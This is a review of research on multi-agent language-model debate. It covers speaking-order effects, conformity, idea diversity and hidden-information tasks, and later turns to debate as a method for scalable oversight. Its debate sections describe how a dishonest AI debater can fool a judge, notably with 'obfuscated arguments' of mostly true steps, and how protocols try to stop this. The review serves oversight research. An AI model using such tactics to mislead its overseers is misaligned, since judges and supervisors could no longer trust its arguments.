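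Speaking order affected the models' influence more when they were closer in ability. When Gemini 2.5 Flash debated with two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, it prevailed in 80.5% of disagreements when it spoke first and 22.0% when it spoke last. Across all pairings, the difference in influence between the two orders shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point between the models' solo accuracies. The difference in group accuracy between the two orders did not reliably depend on the gap in ability.

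The effect on accuracy was much smaller than the effect on influence. Fewer than half of the questions produced a disagreement that counted towards influence, and the strong agent was not always right when the agents disagreed. Both speaking orders beat the strong agent alone, which averaged 62.3%. Xu and colleagues infer from this that the weak agents contributed useful information. However, the strong agent had only one brief attempt when alone and four in a debate, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering its answer. A self-reflection control would have separated these two explanations.

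A vote would have been a poor alternative to debate for these teams. The two weak agents were copies of one model, set to choose their most likely words, so they would nearly always have given the same answer separately and outvoted the strong agent. The vote would then have been about as accurate as the weak model alone, which averaged 41.3%. Debate let the strong agent change the weak agents' answers, whether or not it spoke first.

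The experiment also does not isolate the effect of speaking first. A strong agent that speaks last usually faces two weak agents who already agree, while one that speaks first answers before any majority has formed. Hussain and Nielbo found that models gave up about twice as many correct MMLU answers when facing four wrong peers as when facing one. Some of the 21-point loss of influence may therefore come from the number of agents opposing the strong agent rather than its place in the speaking order. Debates between two agents, or teams with the strong agent in the middle, could help separate these causes.

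### Making the last speaker more stubborn

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the strong agent when it spoke last by giving one side a personality prompt. Agents with low agreeableness had to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and keep their answers unless they saw strong counter-evidence. Agents with high agreeableness had to accommodate others and favour compromise. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, from the same speaking order without personality prompts.

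| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

Prompting the strong agent to be less agreeable recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost by having it speak last. Its influence differed by 20.6 points between the agreeable and disagreeable prompts, almost the same as the difference between speaking first and last.

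More influence for the strong agent did not always lead to better answers. When it was disagreeable and the weak agents were agreeable, its influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but group accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weak agents were sometimes right, and the group may have lost some of their correct answers because they were more compliant.

One debate shows how a group can miss an answer that one of its agents gives when asked alone. The question was how engineers choose the standard dimensions of a key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel or gear to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "the diameter of the shaft" when asked alone. In the debate, two Flash-Lite agents spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave the same answer and justified it. No agent mentioned the shaft's diameter, and the group kept the wrong answer for all four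 rounds.

With the disagreeable prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its own answer and explained that the key's thickness follows from the shaft's diameter. Both weak agents switched in the next round. They could recognise the right answer, but only after another agent had stated it. In the first debate, a supervisor reading the transcript would have seen three agents agree, with no record of the strong agent's independent answer.

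Xu and colleagues also prompted agents to be more or less extraverted. The extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications, but whichever side received an extraversion prompt, high or low, lost three to four points of influence. The prompts may have distracted the agents from the question, though the experiment did not test this.

### When speaking later helps

The first speaker's influence can also fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three agents debate political topics as a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. They tried all six speaking orders and used another model to rate the agents' attitudes from their statements. Speaking order had a significant effect on attitudes in the debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and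 first rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

These debates lasted ten rounds, so the opening had more time to lose its effect. The personas may matter more, because a prompt told each partisan agent which side it supported, so its starting position could not drop out of the discussion as Gemini's answer about the key did. The debates also had no correct answer, so we cannot use them to measure how often a group would recover from an early mistake.

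Later speakers can have the advantage in negotiations. Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, had groups of three agents plan a day trip, and ran each meeting three times so that every agent spoke first, second and third. When the agents' preferences conflicted, fully or in part, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first. When their preferences matched, order made no significant difference. Later speakers could use what the others had already revealed. The first speaker's successful proposals mostly came after it had asked the others what they wanted.

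In *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings without revealing too much about their calendars, first speakers disclosed more private information than later speakers, but their schedules were no better or worse.

Speaking second can also help a debater win over a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, with a weaker model as judge. Each debater spoke three times. In sequential debates, the second debater won significantly more often than chance in every pairing of models but one of the six, OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

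The second debater can answer everything its opponent has said, and in the last round the opponent cannot reply. The judge may therefore have rewarded a real advantage in the argument, a preference for what it read last, or both. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure how many wrong verdicts this produced. The result is compatible with the first-speaker bias in multi-agent debate, because debaters with opposed roles do not adopt each other's answers, and so the first cannot win by getting its opponent to agree.

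### Writing in order and reading in order

The order in which agents write affects what they say, whereas the order in which a model reads their answers affects only how much weight it gives each one. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reading order on its own by changing only where the correct answers appeared in the list that each agent read. Ten agents followed Du and colleagues' procedure for one round of debate, so they wrote their first answers independently, before reading the list.

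Putting the correct answers last greatly improved accuracy for the weaker models. On logical deduction problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 70.4% in an ordinary debate to 81.8%. The largest gain was 24.4 points, for a small DeepSeek model on a test about geometric shapes. GPT-4o mini gained about three to four points on these two tests and nothing on mathematics. A stronger Qwen model gained nothing on logical deduction, where it already scored 94%.

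Later answers carried more weight whether or not they were right. In a separate test on a few selected questions, placing 20 wrong answers after 40 correct ones changed the result by 50%. The effect seemed to come from recency rather than from correct answers being easier to recognise when they came last.

Putting the correct answers last requires the answer key, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the agent whose answer had the most support last. This produced smaller gains, mostly between zero and four points, and it gives the favourable last position to an answer that most agents already support. With the small DeepSeek model, it raised accuracy on logical deduction from 76.0% to 85.2%, but a plain vote scored 86.8%.

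First speakers can therefore have more influence on a debate even if models give more weight to the last thing they read. In a sequential debate, the second and third answers may already be copies of the first, so a reader who gives them extra weight also favors the first speaker's view. When the strong agent spoke last in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, its peers read its answer last before each new round. If those peers had the same reading bias as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the bias did not make up for the strong agent's late start.

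A simultaneous protocol removes the effect of writing order. In the first round, every agent answers before seeing any other agent's answer, so the transcript includes each agent's independent view. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer about the shaft would have appeared there even if the model later gave it up. In later rounds, the agents can still follow a majority, but no agent has seen more of the current round than another.

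Agents that start with an answer of their own may also be slow to abandon it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members of two- and three-agent debates ended with their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Even when the experimenters told a challenger to disagree, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B assigned to its own answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points. This persistence protects independent answers from the influence of early speakers, but it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

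Reading order still has an effect when debaters write simultaneously. Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling the order did not improve average accuracy over keeping it fixed, though shuffling does stop the same agent from always having the best position. Showing a judge the debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, works only if the debaters wrote simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the first, so reversing the order would put the reply before the argument it answers.

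## Are good contributions blocked when models take turns?

People forget ideas while they wait to speak, but this cause of production blocking is largely absent in language models. If a program called models one at a time and hid each model's output from the others, each would receive the same prompt as if they had all written at once.

Models can also forget ideas that they leave out of their messages. In some of the discussions that Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran for *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a model wrote each message using only the text of the discussion so far. If an agent thinks of an idea but leaves it out of its message, it has to find the idea again on its next turn, however long or short the wait. A program could prevent this loss by saving each agent's notes.

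A group of models could still miss a good contribution for other reasons. Reading the transcript may steer an agent towards ideas others have already written down. An agent may never mention a fact that only it has. Limits on words, rounds or the final summary may also cut something an agent did say.

### How varied are a group's ideas?

Chen and colleagues studied how discussion affects the variety of ideas. In most of their experiments, three copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic in machine learning, such as causal reasoning or robotics, for four rounds. One agent then turned the discussion into a single research proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics and measured how much the resulting proposals differed.

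Their main measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set of *n* proposals contains. A program computes the similarity in meaning between every pair of proposals, puts these similarities in a matrix, and divides the matrix by *n*. If the eigenvalues of the result are λ₁, …, λₙ, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The Vendi score is 1 for identical proposals and *n* for *n* proposals with nothing in common. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75. Five doctoral students compared pairs of proposal sets and judged which set in each pair was more diverse. The Vendi score matched their majority judgment in 87% of cases.

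The table compares groups whose agents had different roles. DeepSeek-V3 also graded 60 proposals from each kind of group on a ten-point scale.

| Roles in the group | Diversity, all topics pooled | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
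| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| AI, biology and medical researchers | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The gap between 8.08 and 4.65 comes from the agents' roles. It is not evidence of production blocking, because agents in both groups took turns. The AI, biology and medical researchers kept combining their three fields, and "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their titles. The students' high score also depends on pooling proposals from all 20 topics. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared proposals on the same topic, and groups of senior researchers averaged 3.13 while groups of students averaged 2.24.

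A more varied set of proposals is not necessarily more original. The students' proposals scored lowest for novelty and highest for workability, while overall quality differed little between groups. The same model that wrote the proposals also graded them, so these grades are weaker evidence than the diversity scores, which the experimenters had checked against human judgments.

Larger groups produced slightly more varied proposals, with average diversity within a topic rising from 3.09 for three agents to 3.32 for seven. Chen and colleagues emphasise that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which they interpret as growing overlap between agents. But each session produced one proposal however many agents took part, so diversity per agent would have fallen to 0.44 (3.09 divided by seven) even if the extra agents had changed nothing. Among people, production blocking gets worse as groups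 grow, and these figures show no such loss. However, a measure based on final proposals could miss ideas that agents lost earlier in the session.

The sessions with a leader provide more direct evidence that early messages can narrow a discussion. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the collaborators' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message. In the student groups, later messages had a similarity of 0.44 to the first speaker's. In one session on neuroscience, the leader asked for applications and limitations of neuroimaging, and the final proposal was about neuroimaging for disorders of memory and decision-making. In a student group discussing causal reasoning, an agent instead raised its own question of how to check causal assumptions when the true causal structure is unknown.

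Part of this difference arises because collaborators were prompted to follow the leader's assignments. Xu and colleagues' question about the shaft is a clearer case of a transcript blocking a contribution, because Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the correct answer, which it could have given, even though nobody had told it to follow the others.

### What blind writing changes

If reading the transcript narrows what agents write, they might do better to write something before reading it. Chen and colleagues tested this with the nominal group technique, a method from human meetings in which people write down their ideas separately before discussing them. They also tested a format in which a program randomly divided the agents into subgroups each round, and agents could read only messages from subgroups they had been in.

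Ideas were most varied at the start of the discussion when agents had written blind. The subgroups' ideas became more varied midway, and their members criticised one another most often in the later turns. Chen and colleagues conclude that blind writing "effectively mitigates production blocking and anchoring effects", where anchoring means being drawn towards ideas already proposed.

Blind writing changes two things at once, because agents neither wait for one another nor read one another's ideas. Diehl and Stroebe separated these changes by making some students wait without hearing anyone. Chen and colleagues had no such condition, but for models it would have been the same as blind writing. Any benefit of blind writing must therefore come from not reading the other agents' ideas. Writing blind can reduce anchoring, but it can't remove human-style production blocking, because these agents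 had none.

The final proposals did not keep the early variety either. The next table gives the average diversity of the final proposals within a topic. In the full-view format, agents took turns and read everything anyone had written.

| Model and roles | Turns with full view | Blind writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
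| GPT-5.1, researchers from three fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Blind writing produced less variety than taking turns for the senior researchers and for GPT-5.1, and made no reliable difference for the students. With GPT-5.1, blind writing produced more variety than the standard discussion format, which scored only 1.66. Agents took turns in that format too, so waiting cannot explain why one turn-taking format produced more variety than blind writing and the other produced less.

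These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reading, because the formats differed in who spoke as well as in what agents could see. In the blind-writing format, the leader stayed out of the second and third rounds. Some of the figures also conflict. Chen and colleagues say that the standard format produced the least diversity with DeepSeek-V3, but elsewhere they give it a score of 3.09, well above blind writing. The safest conclusion is that writing blind makes first drafts more varied but does not consistently improve the group's final output.

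Some of the sameness comes from using copies of one model. In the standard format, where agents take turns, groups of three student agents averaged 2.76 for diversity when all three were DeepSeek-V3 and 3.40 when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 replaced two of them. There was no such gain in a smaller test on five topics.

### When reading other ideas helps

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, found that models can benefit from seeing one another's ideas. Teams of three or six had to propose one solution to each of several problems, such as reducing plastic waste, or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea to hide differences in style. Five people then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from. The creativity score was the product of the two ratings,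 each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The 4,541 ideas from model teams averaged 0.297, and the 341 from human teams averaged 0.151. The models' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful. But single models averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, so most of the advantage over people did not come from discussion. The human teams had up to 12 minutes to talk about each problem, and waiting to speak may have held them back. We can't tell how much from this experiment, because no people worked alone.

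Discussion helped one model far more than another. GPT-4.1 answers without first reasoning at length, while o3 is a reasoning model, used here at its high reasoning setting.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.253 | 0.306 |
| Three agents propose and rate ideas without discussion | 0.212 | 0.322 |
| Open discussion, then a summary | 0.224 | 0.329 |
| Agents accept, revise or replace the current idea | 0.277 | 0.345 |
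| Agents first seek novelty, then make the ideas practical | 0.296 | 0.324 |
| One new idea per turn, with a vote after each | 0.308 | 0.343 |

For GPT-4.1, the best procedure scored 45% higher than having agents propose and rate ideas without discussion. For o3, the largest gain was about 7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already do internally some of what discussion does for a simpler model. The o3 result is probably the better guide to current leading models.

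GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.224 in open discussion, lower than one agent working alone. Procedures that made agents keep proposing alternatives or revise the current idea did better, even after Hu and colleagues adjusted for the amount of text.

The same experiment includes the nearest equivalent to Diehl and Stroebe's comparison between talking and nominal groups. In some teams, three agents proposed ideas independently, while in others each agent read the earlier ideas before adding its own. All the agents then rated the ideas, and the highest-rated one became the team's answer. Across 240 answers from several kinds of model team, those from agents that worked independently scored 0.033 lower, mainly because they were less novel.

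This is the reverse of what happens in people, but the two experiments measured different things. Diehl and Stroebe counted each group's ideas, whereas Hu and colleagues rated the one idea each team selected. The agents that could read earlier ideas were also told to produce something different. Copies of one model can easily produce the same idea when they work separately, and seeing earlier ideas lets them avoid repeats. Since a model loses nothing by waiting, taking turns can be an advantage if the models are prompted for new ideas.

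Adding members did not help. GPT-4.1 teams averaged 0.280 with three agents and 0.271 with six, while human teams averaged 0.155 with three members and 0.142 with six. Neither difference was reliable. The larger GPT-4.1 teams had more novel but less useful ideas, while the larger human teams tended to have less novel but more useful ones.

An earlier study, *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025), reported that groups of agents wrote better research proposals than a single agent that reflected on its own ideas, though groups without senior roles did not. In prompts published in 2026, Chen and colleagues ask the lone agent for a proposal that "reflects the natural limitations of individual reflection", and describe the group's knowledge as more comprehensive. If the 2025 experiment used similar prompts, its lone agents were instructed to do worse, which is a reason for caution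 about the result.

### Facts that only one agent holds

In all these experiments, the agents had access to much the same information. A group can lose more when each member knows something the others don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks built to test this.

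One task asks four agents where to evacuate people: West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. Each agent then has one further fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
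- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together mean the bridge will soon flood, and the other two suggest the tunnel is unsafe. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. No agent can work this out alone, and the agents don't learn from the prompt that the others know different things.

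Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from research on people. GPT-4.1 generated 200 more, of which they kept 57. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share, before any discussion. So if a group fails such a task, it isn't simply because the problem was too hard for its members.

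Across 15 models, groups with divided information averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best group, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one agent with all the facts. Discussion made no difference for GPT-5 nano. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may share information better.

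People also struggle with such tasks. On the three tasks they wrote themselves, Li and colleagues compared human groups with groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 used complete information better than people did, but was worse at assembling it.

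Li and colleagues varied how information reached the group to find out where the discussions failed. They measured the share of correct decisions on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion format | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| A program adds each agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

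Both models nearly always decided correctly once all the facts were in the transcript. They could remember and combine the facts, so they failed mainly because the facts never came up. A summary cannot add a fact that nobody has mentioned, which may be why it helped GPT-4.1 so little.

The size of these gains is uncertain because ordinary discussion did unusually badly here. GPT-4.1 had averaged 32.1% across the benchmark's four-agent tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had averaged 55.0% across all 65 tasks. Full disclosure would still be a large improvement over those higher averages.

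Telling agents to share information fixed only part of the problem. On the three tasks used for the human comparison, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3% to 36.7% with a prompt stating that agents might hold different information, and to 46.7% with one instructing them to share everything. Conformity probably contributed to the rest of the failure. The facts that everyone knew favoured a wrong answer, so all four agents often started with the same view. In the weaker groups, they agreed on a town before the remaining facts came out. The format for exchanging facts also required each agent to give a reason the leading option might be wrong, so it addressed early agreement as well as unshared facts.

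The problem tended to get worse in larger groups. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and by only 0.6 points with seven, though groups of six did better than groups of five, and each group size had its own tasks. Some decline is to be expected because larger groups have more facts to share. If each agent mentions its key fact with probability 0.8, all the facts come up in 0.8³ = 51% of three-agent groups but only 0.8⁷ = 21% of seven-agent groups. Unlike production blocking, this would happen even if every agent had unlimited time to speak.

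### Limits on turns and summaries

If agents left things out because they had too few turns, longer discussions should help. On the hidden-profile tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty. The experiment used only three tasks, so the fall may be due to chance, but fifteen turns were enough for each agent to mention one fact. Hu and colleagues likewise found no difference in creativity between discussions of 30 and 60 turns.

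They also tested whether the wrong agents were speaking. In some discussions, agents rated how much they could add, and the one with the highest rating spoke next. This lowered creativity by about 0.015 compared with a random order, though it should have helped if turn-taking had been blocking the best contributions. The agents may have been poor judges of how much they could add.

A tight limit on turns can still reduce what an agent contributes. In Chen and colleagues' sessions, the collaborators under a leader wrote an average of 337 words in total, compared with 1,203 for the agents in student groups. Each message differed from the earlier discussion by about the same amount in both cases, so the collaborators apparently had something new to add each time they spoke.

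Contributions can also be lost at the end, when the group turns its discussion into one answer. In Hu and colleagues' open discussions, a randomly chosen agent summarised up to 60 turns in 80 to 100 words. In Chen and colleagues' subgroup format, the leader wrote the final answer after reading only the last few rounds, for example the last two. An objection from the first round would not reach the leader unless another agent repeated it. Neither study varied the summary while keeping the discussion the same, so nobody knows how much these steps harm the answer. o3 did about as well in open discussion as in the other formats, so a short summary does not always ruin the result.

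Agents that choose one idea by vote may favour familiar proposals. When three GPT-4.1 agents proposed ideas and picked the one they rated highest, the result scored 0.212, below the 0.253 for a single agent. The selected ideas were useful but not very novel. However, when Hu and colleagues gave other teams access to the five runners-up during a later discussion, creativity did not improve, so there is little sign that those teams had discarded something better.

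### When one objection matters

In brainstorming, losing some ideas matters little if others are just as good. Suppose a group has 20 equally good ideas and independently loses each one with probability 0.5. It will lose all of them with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. But if only one agent has noticed an error in a proof, and the group loses that objection with the same probability, the supervisor misses the error half the time.

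Creativity scores therefore don't predict well how a group would review someone else's work. The hidden-profile tasks are closer to that kind of review, because one missing fact can lead the whole group to the wrong answer. A supervisor who saw four agents agree on East Town couldn't tell that one of them knew about the fire.

These tasks may exaggerate the danger because an agent had no reason to think its fact was special, whereas an agent that finds a bug in a program usually knows that the bug matters. They may also understate the danger because the facts were certain. A real objection may be mistaken, and the agent that raises it may drop it when its peers disagree.

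An agent told to disagree may have nothing useful to say. Li and colleagues instructed one of four agents to dissent on the three tasks they had written. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Gemini agents had already been sharing their facts well, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted this.

Passing every agent's information directly to the group worked much better, but each agent had only a few facts to share. An agent that has inspected a large program cannot usefully report everything it read, and a critic with a word limit may have to choose among the flaws it found. The critic could leave out the decisive flaw even if it never had to wait and no other agent had influenced it.

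## Do opposed debaters before a judge avoid these failures?

A group can miss an error because the one agent that noticed it gives way to its peers or never mentions it. Adversarial debate gives an agent a reason to look for the error and keep pointing it out. If one debater makes a false claim, the other wins by exposing it and risks losing by letting it pass.

### Why yielding should not pay

Opposed debaters have no majority to join, and they lose if they concede. They also never have to agree, because the judge's verdict ends the debate.

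A debater can also win with a single good objection. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater if its opponent shows a flaw in any one of its arguments. In human debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. A lone correct peer rarely persuaded GPT-4o in the scripted test by Hao and colleagues, but in an adversarial debate that peer would only have to convince the judge.

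The rule works better for proofs than for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece may change little. For such cases, Irving and his co-authors suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this approach needs testing.

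Irving and his co-authors also considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, and two debaters could then win together by telling consistent lies. The judge depends on Bob to point out Alice's errors, and Bob has a reason to do so only if he benefits.

### Narrowing a long claim to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a debate can settle a question too big for the judge. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test all 64.

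Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob disputes a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
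| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, and Alice loses. The judge has added six pairs of numbers and tested whether one number is prime. A dispute over the first billion numbers would take about 30 splits. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

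Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, shows how far this could go in principle. Suppose the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice submits an answer *x* to a question *q* and Bob replies with an objection *y*, Alice can win against any reply when

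∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that she has an answer that survives every possible objection. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

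The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and his co-authors call it an analogy, and they ran only a small experiment. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but it sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time after a debate that revealed six. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to name its digit in advance, so requiring that commitment made it harder to lie. The second player had a slight advantage, as the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

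### Errors that neither debater can locate

In the prime example, Bob has to identify which half of the range contains the error. A debater with unlimited computing power could do this, but an actual model might confidently reject the total without being able to locate the error.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people could exploit this in debates on physics questions. They had found rules to prevent several other dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but none to prevent what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

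A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its own errors are. It picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten such claims will be false, but the debater can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit cryptography challenge number. An honest debater can prove with a standard test that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors themselves, which is far harder than proving that they exist. A judge might not be fooled here because the honest proof is so much simpler.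 In the physics debates, honest arguments were also long, and a single mistake could make them fail. The dishonest debater could therefore make the same objection as the honest one, that the other side's argument probably contained an error.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on interactive proofs, show that a reviewer without an opponent's help who checks one of a conference schedule's *J* requirements at random finds a single conflict with probability 1/*J*. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one error, the reviewer would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it. An opponent spares the reviewer this search only if they can point to the error. If they know only that an error exists, the group loses a correct objection even though nobody has yielded or kept quiet.

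Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or so robust that a few errors would not overturn it. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, even if the expert cannot justify that confidence in steps a layperson could check.

Later protocols try to keep the honest debater's task manageable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks such as drafting a legal contract. If a computation takes *T* steps and an amount *S* of memory, the honest debater's work in the paper's simplest protocol grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is little more than doing the task once, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge's work grows with *S* log *T*. The number of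 human judgements stays constant however long the task is, so a person might read a few disputed sentences instead of the whole contract.

This protocol requires debaters that can write out their reasoning in steps a careful person could check. The honest debater must also be able to work through all the steps itself. The method therefore helps with arguments that are too long for a person but not for a model, and it does not address arguments that are too long for both.

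In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another protocol, prover–estimator debate, in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its estimate is too high or too low. A prover with an obfuscated argument doesn't know which of its own claims are false, so it cannot reliably show that the estimates are wrong.

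The guarantee for honest provers assumes stability, meaning that the right answer has a supporting argument that small changes in the estimates would not overturn. A long chain of steps can easily fail this condition. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 90% chance of being right. At 99.9% per step, that falls to about 37%. A judge or estimator would have to distinguish 99.99% confidence from 99.9%, which would be hard for either.

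All of these protocols also need an honest debater that doubts the false claim in the first place.

### Adding a critic for a weaker judge

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see a passage that the debaters could quote. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of it came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments gave weak judges the same information as the debaters on several kinds of reasoning task. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges could do worse with debate than when answering alone.

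Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, and their judge was a weaker model than the debaters. In their critic format, the critic was a second copy of the strong model that wrote the solution. The two copies argued for two rounds, writing simultaneously. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The baseline was open consultancy.

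Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could do well on accuracy by approving nearly everything. Elasky and his co-authors therefore used macro-F1. For correct solutions, F1 is

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, *b* the number of wrong ones it approves and *c* the number of correct ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent one for wrong solutions. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%.

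The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
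| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
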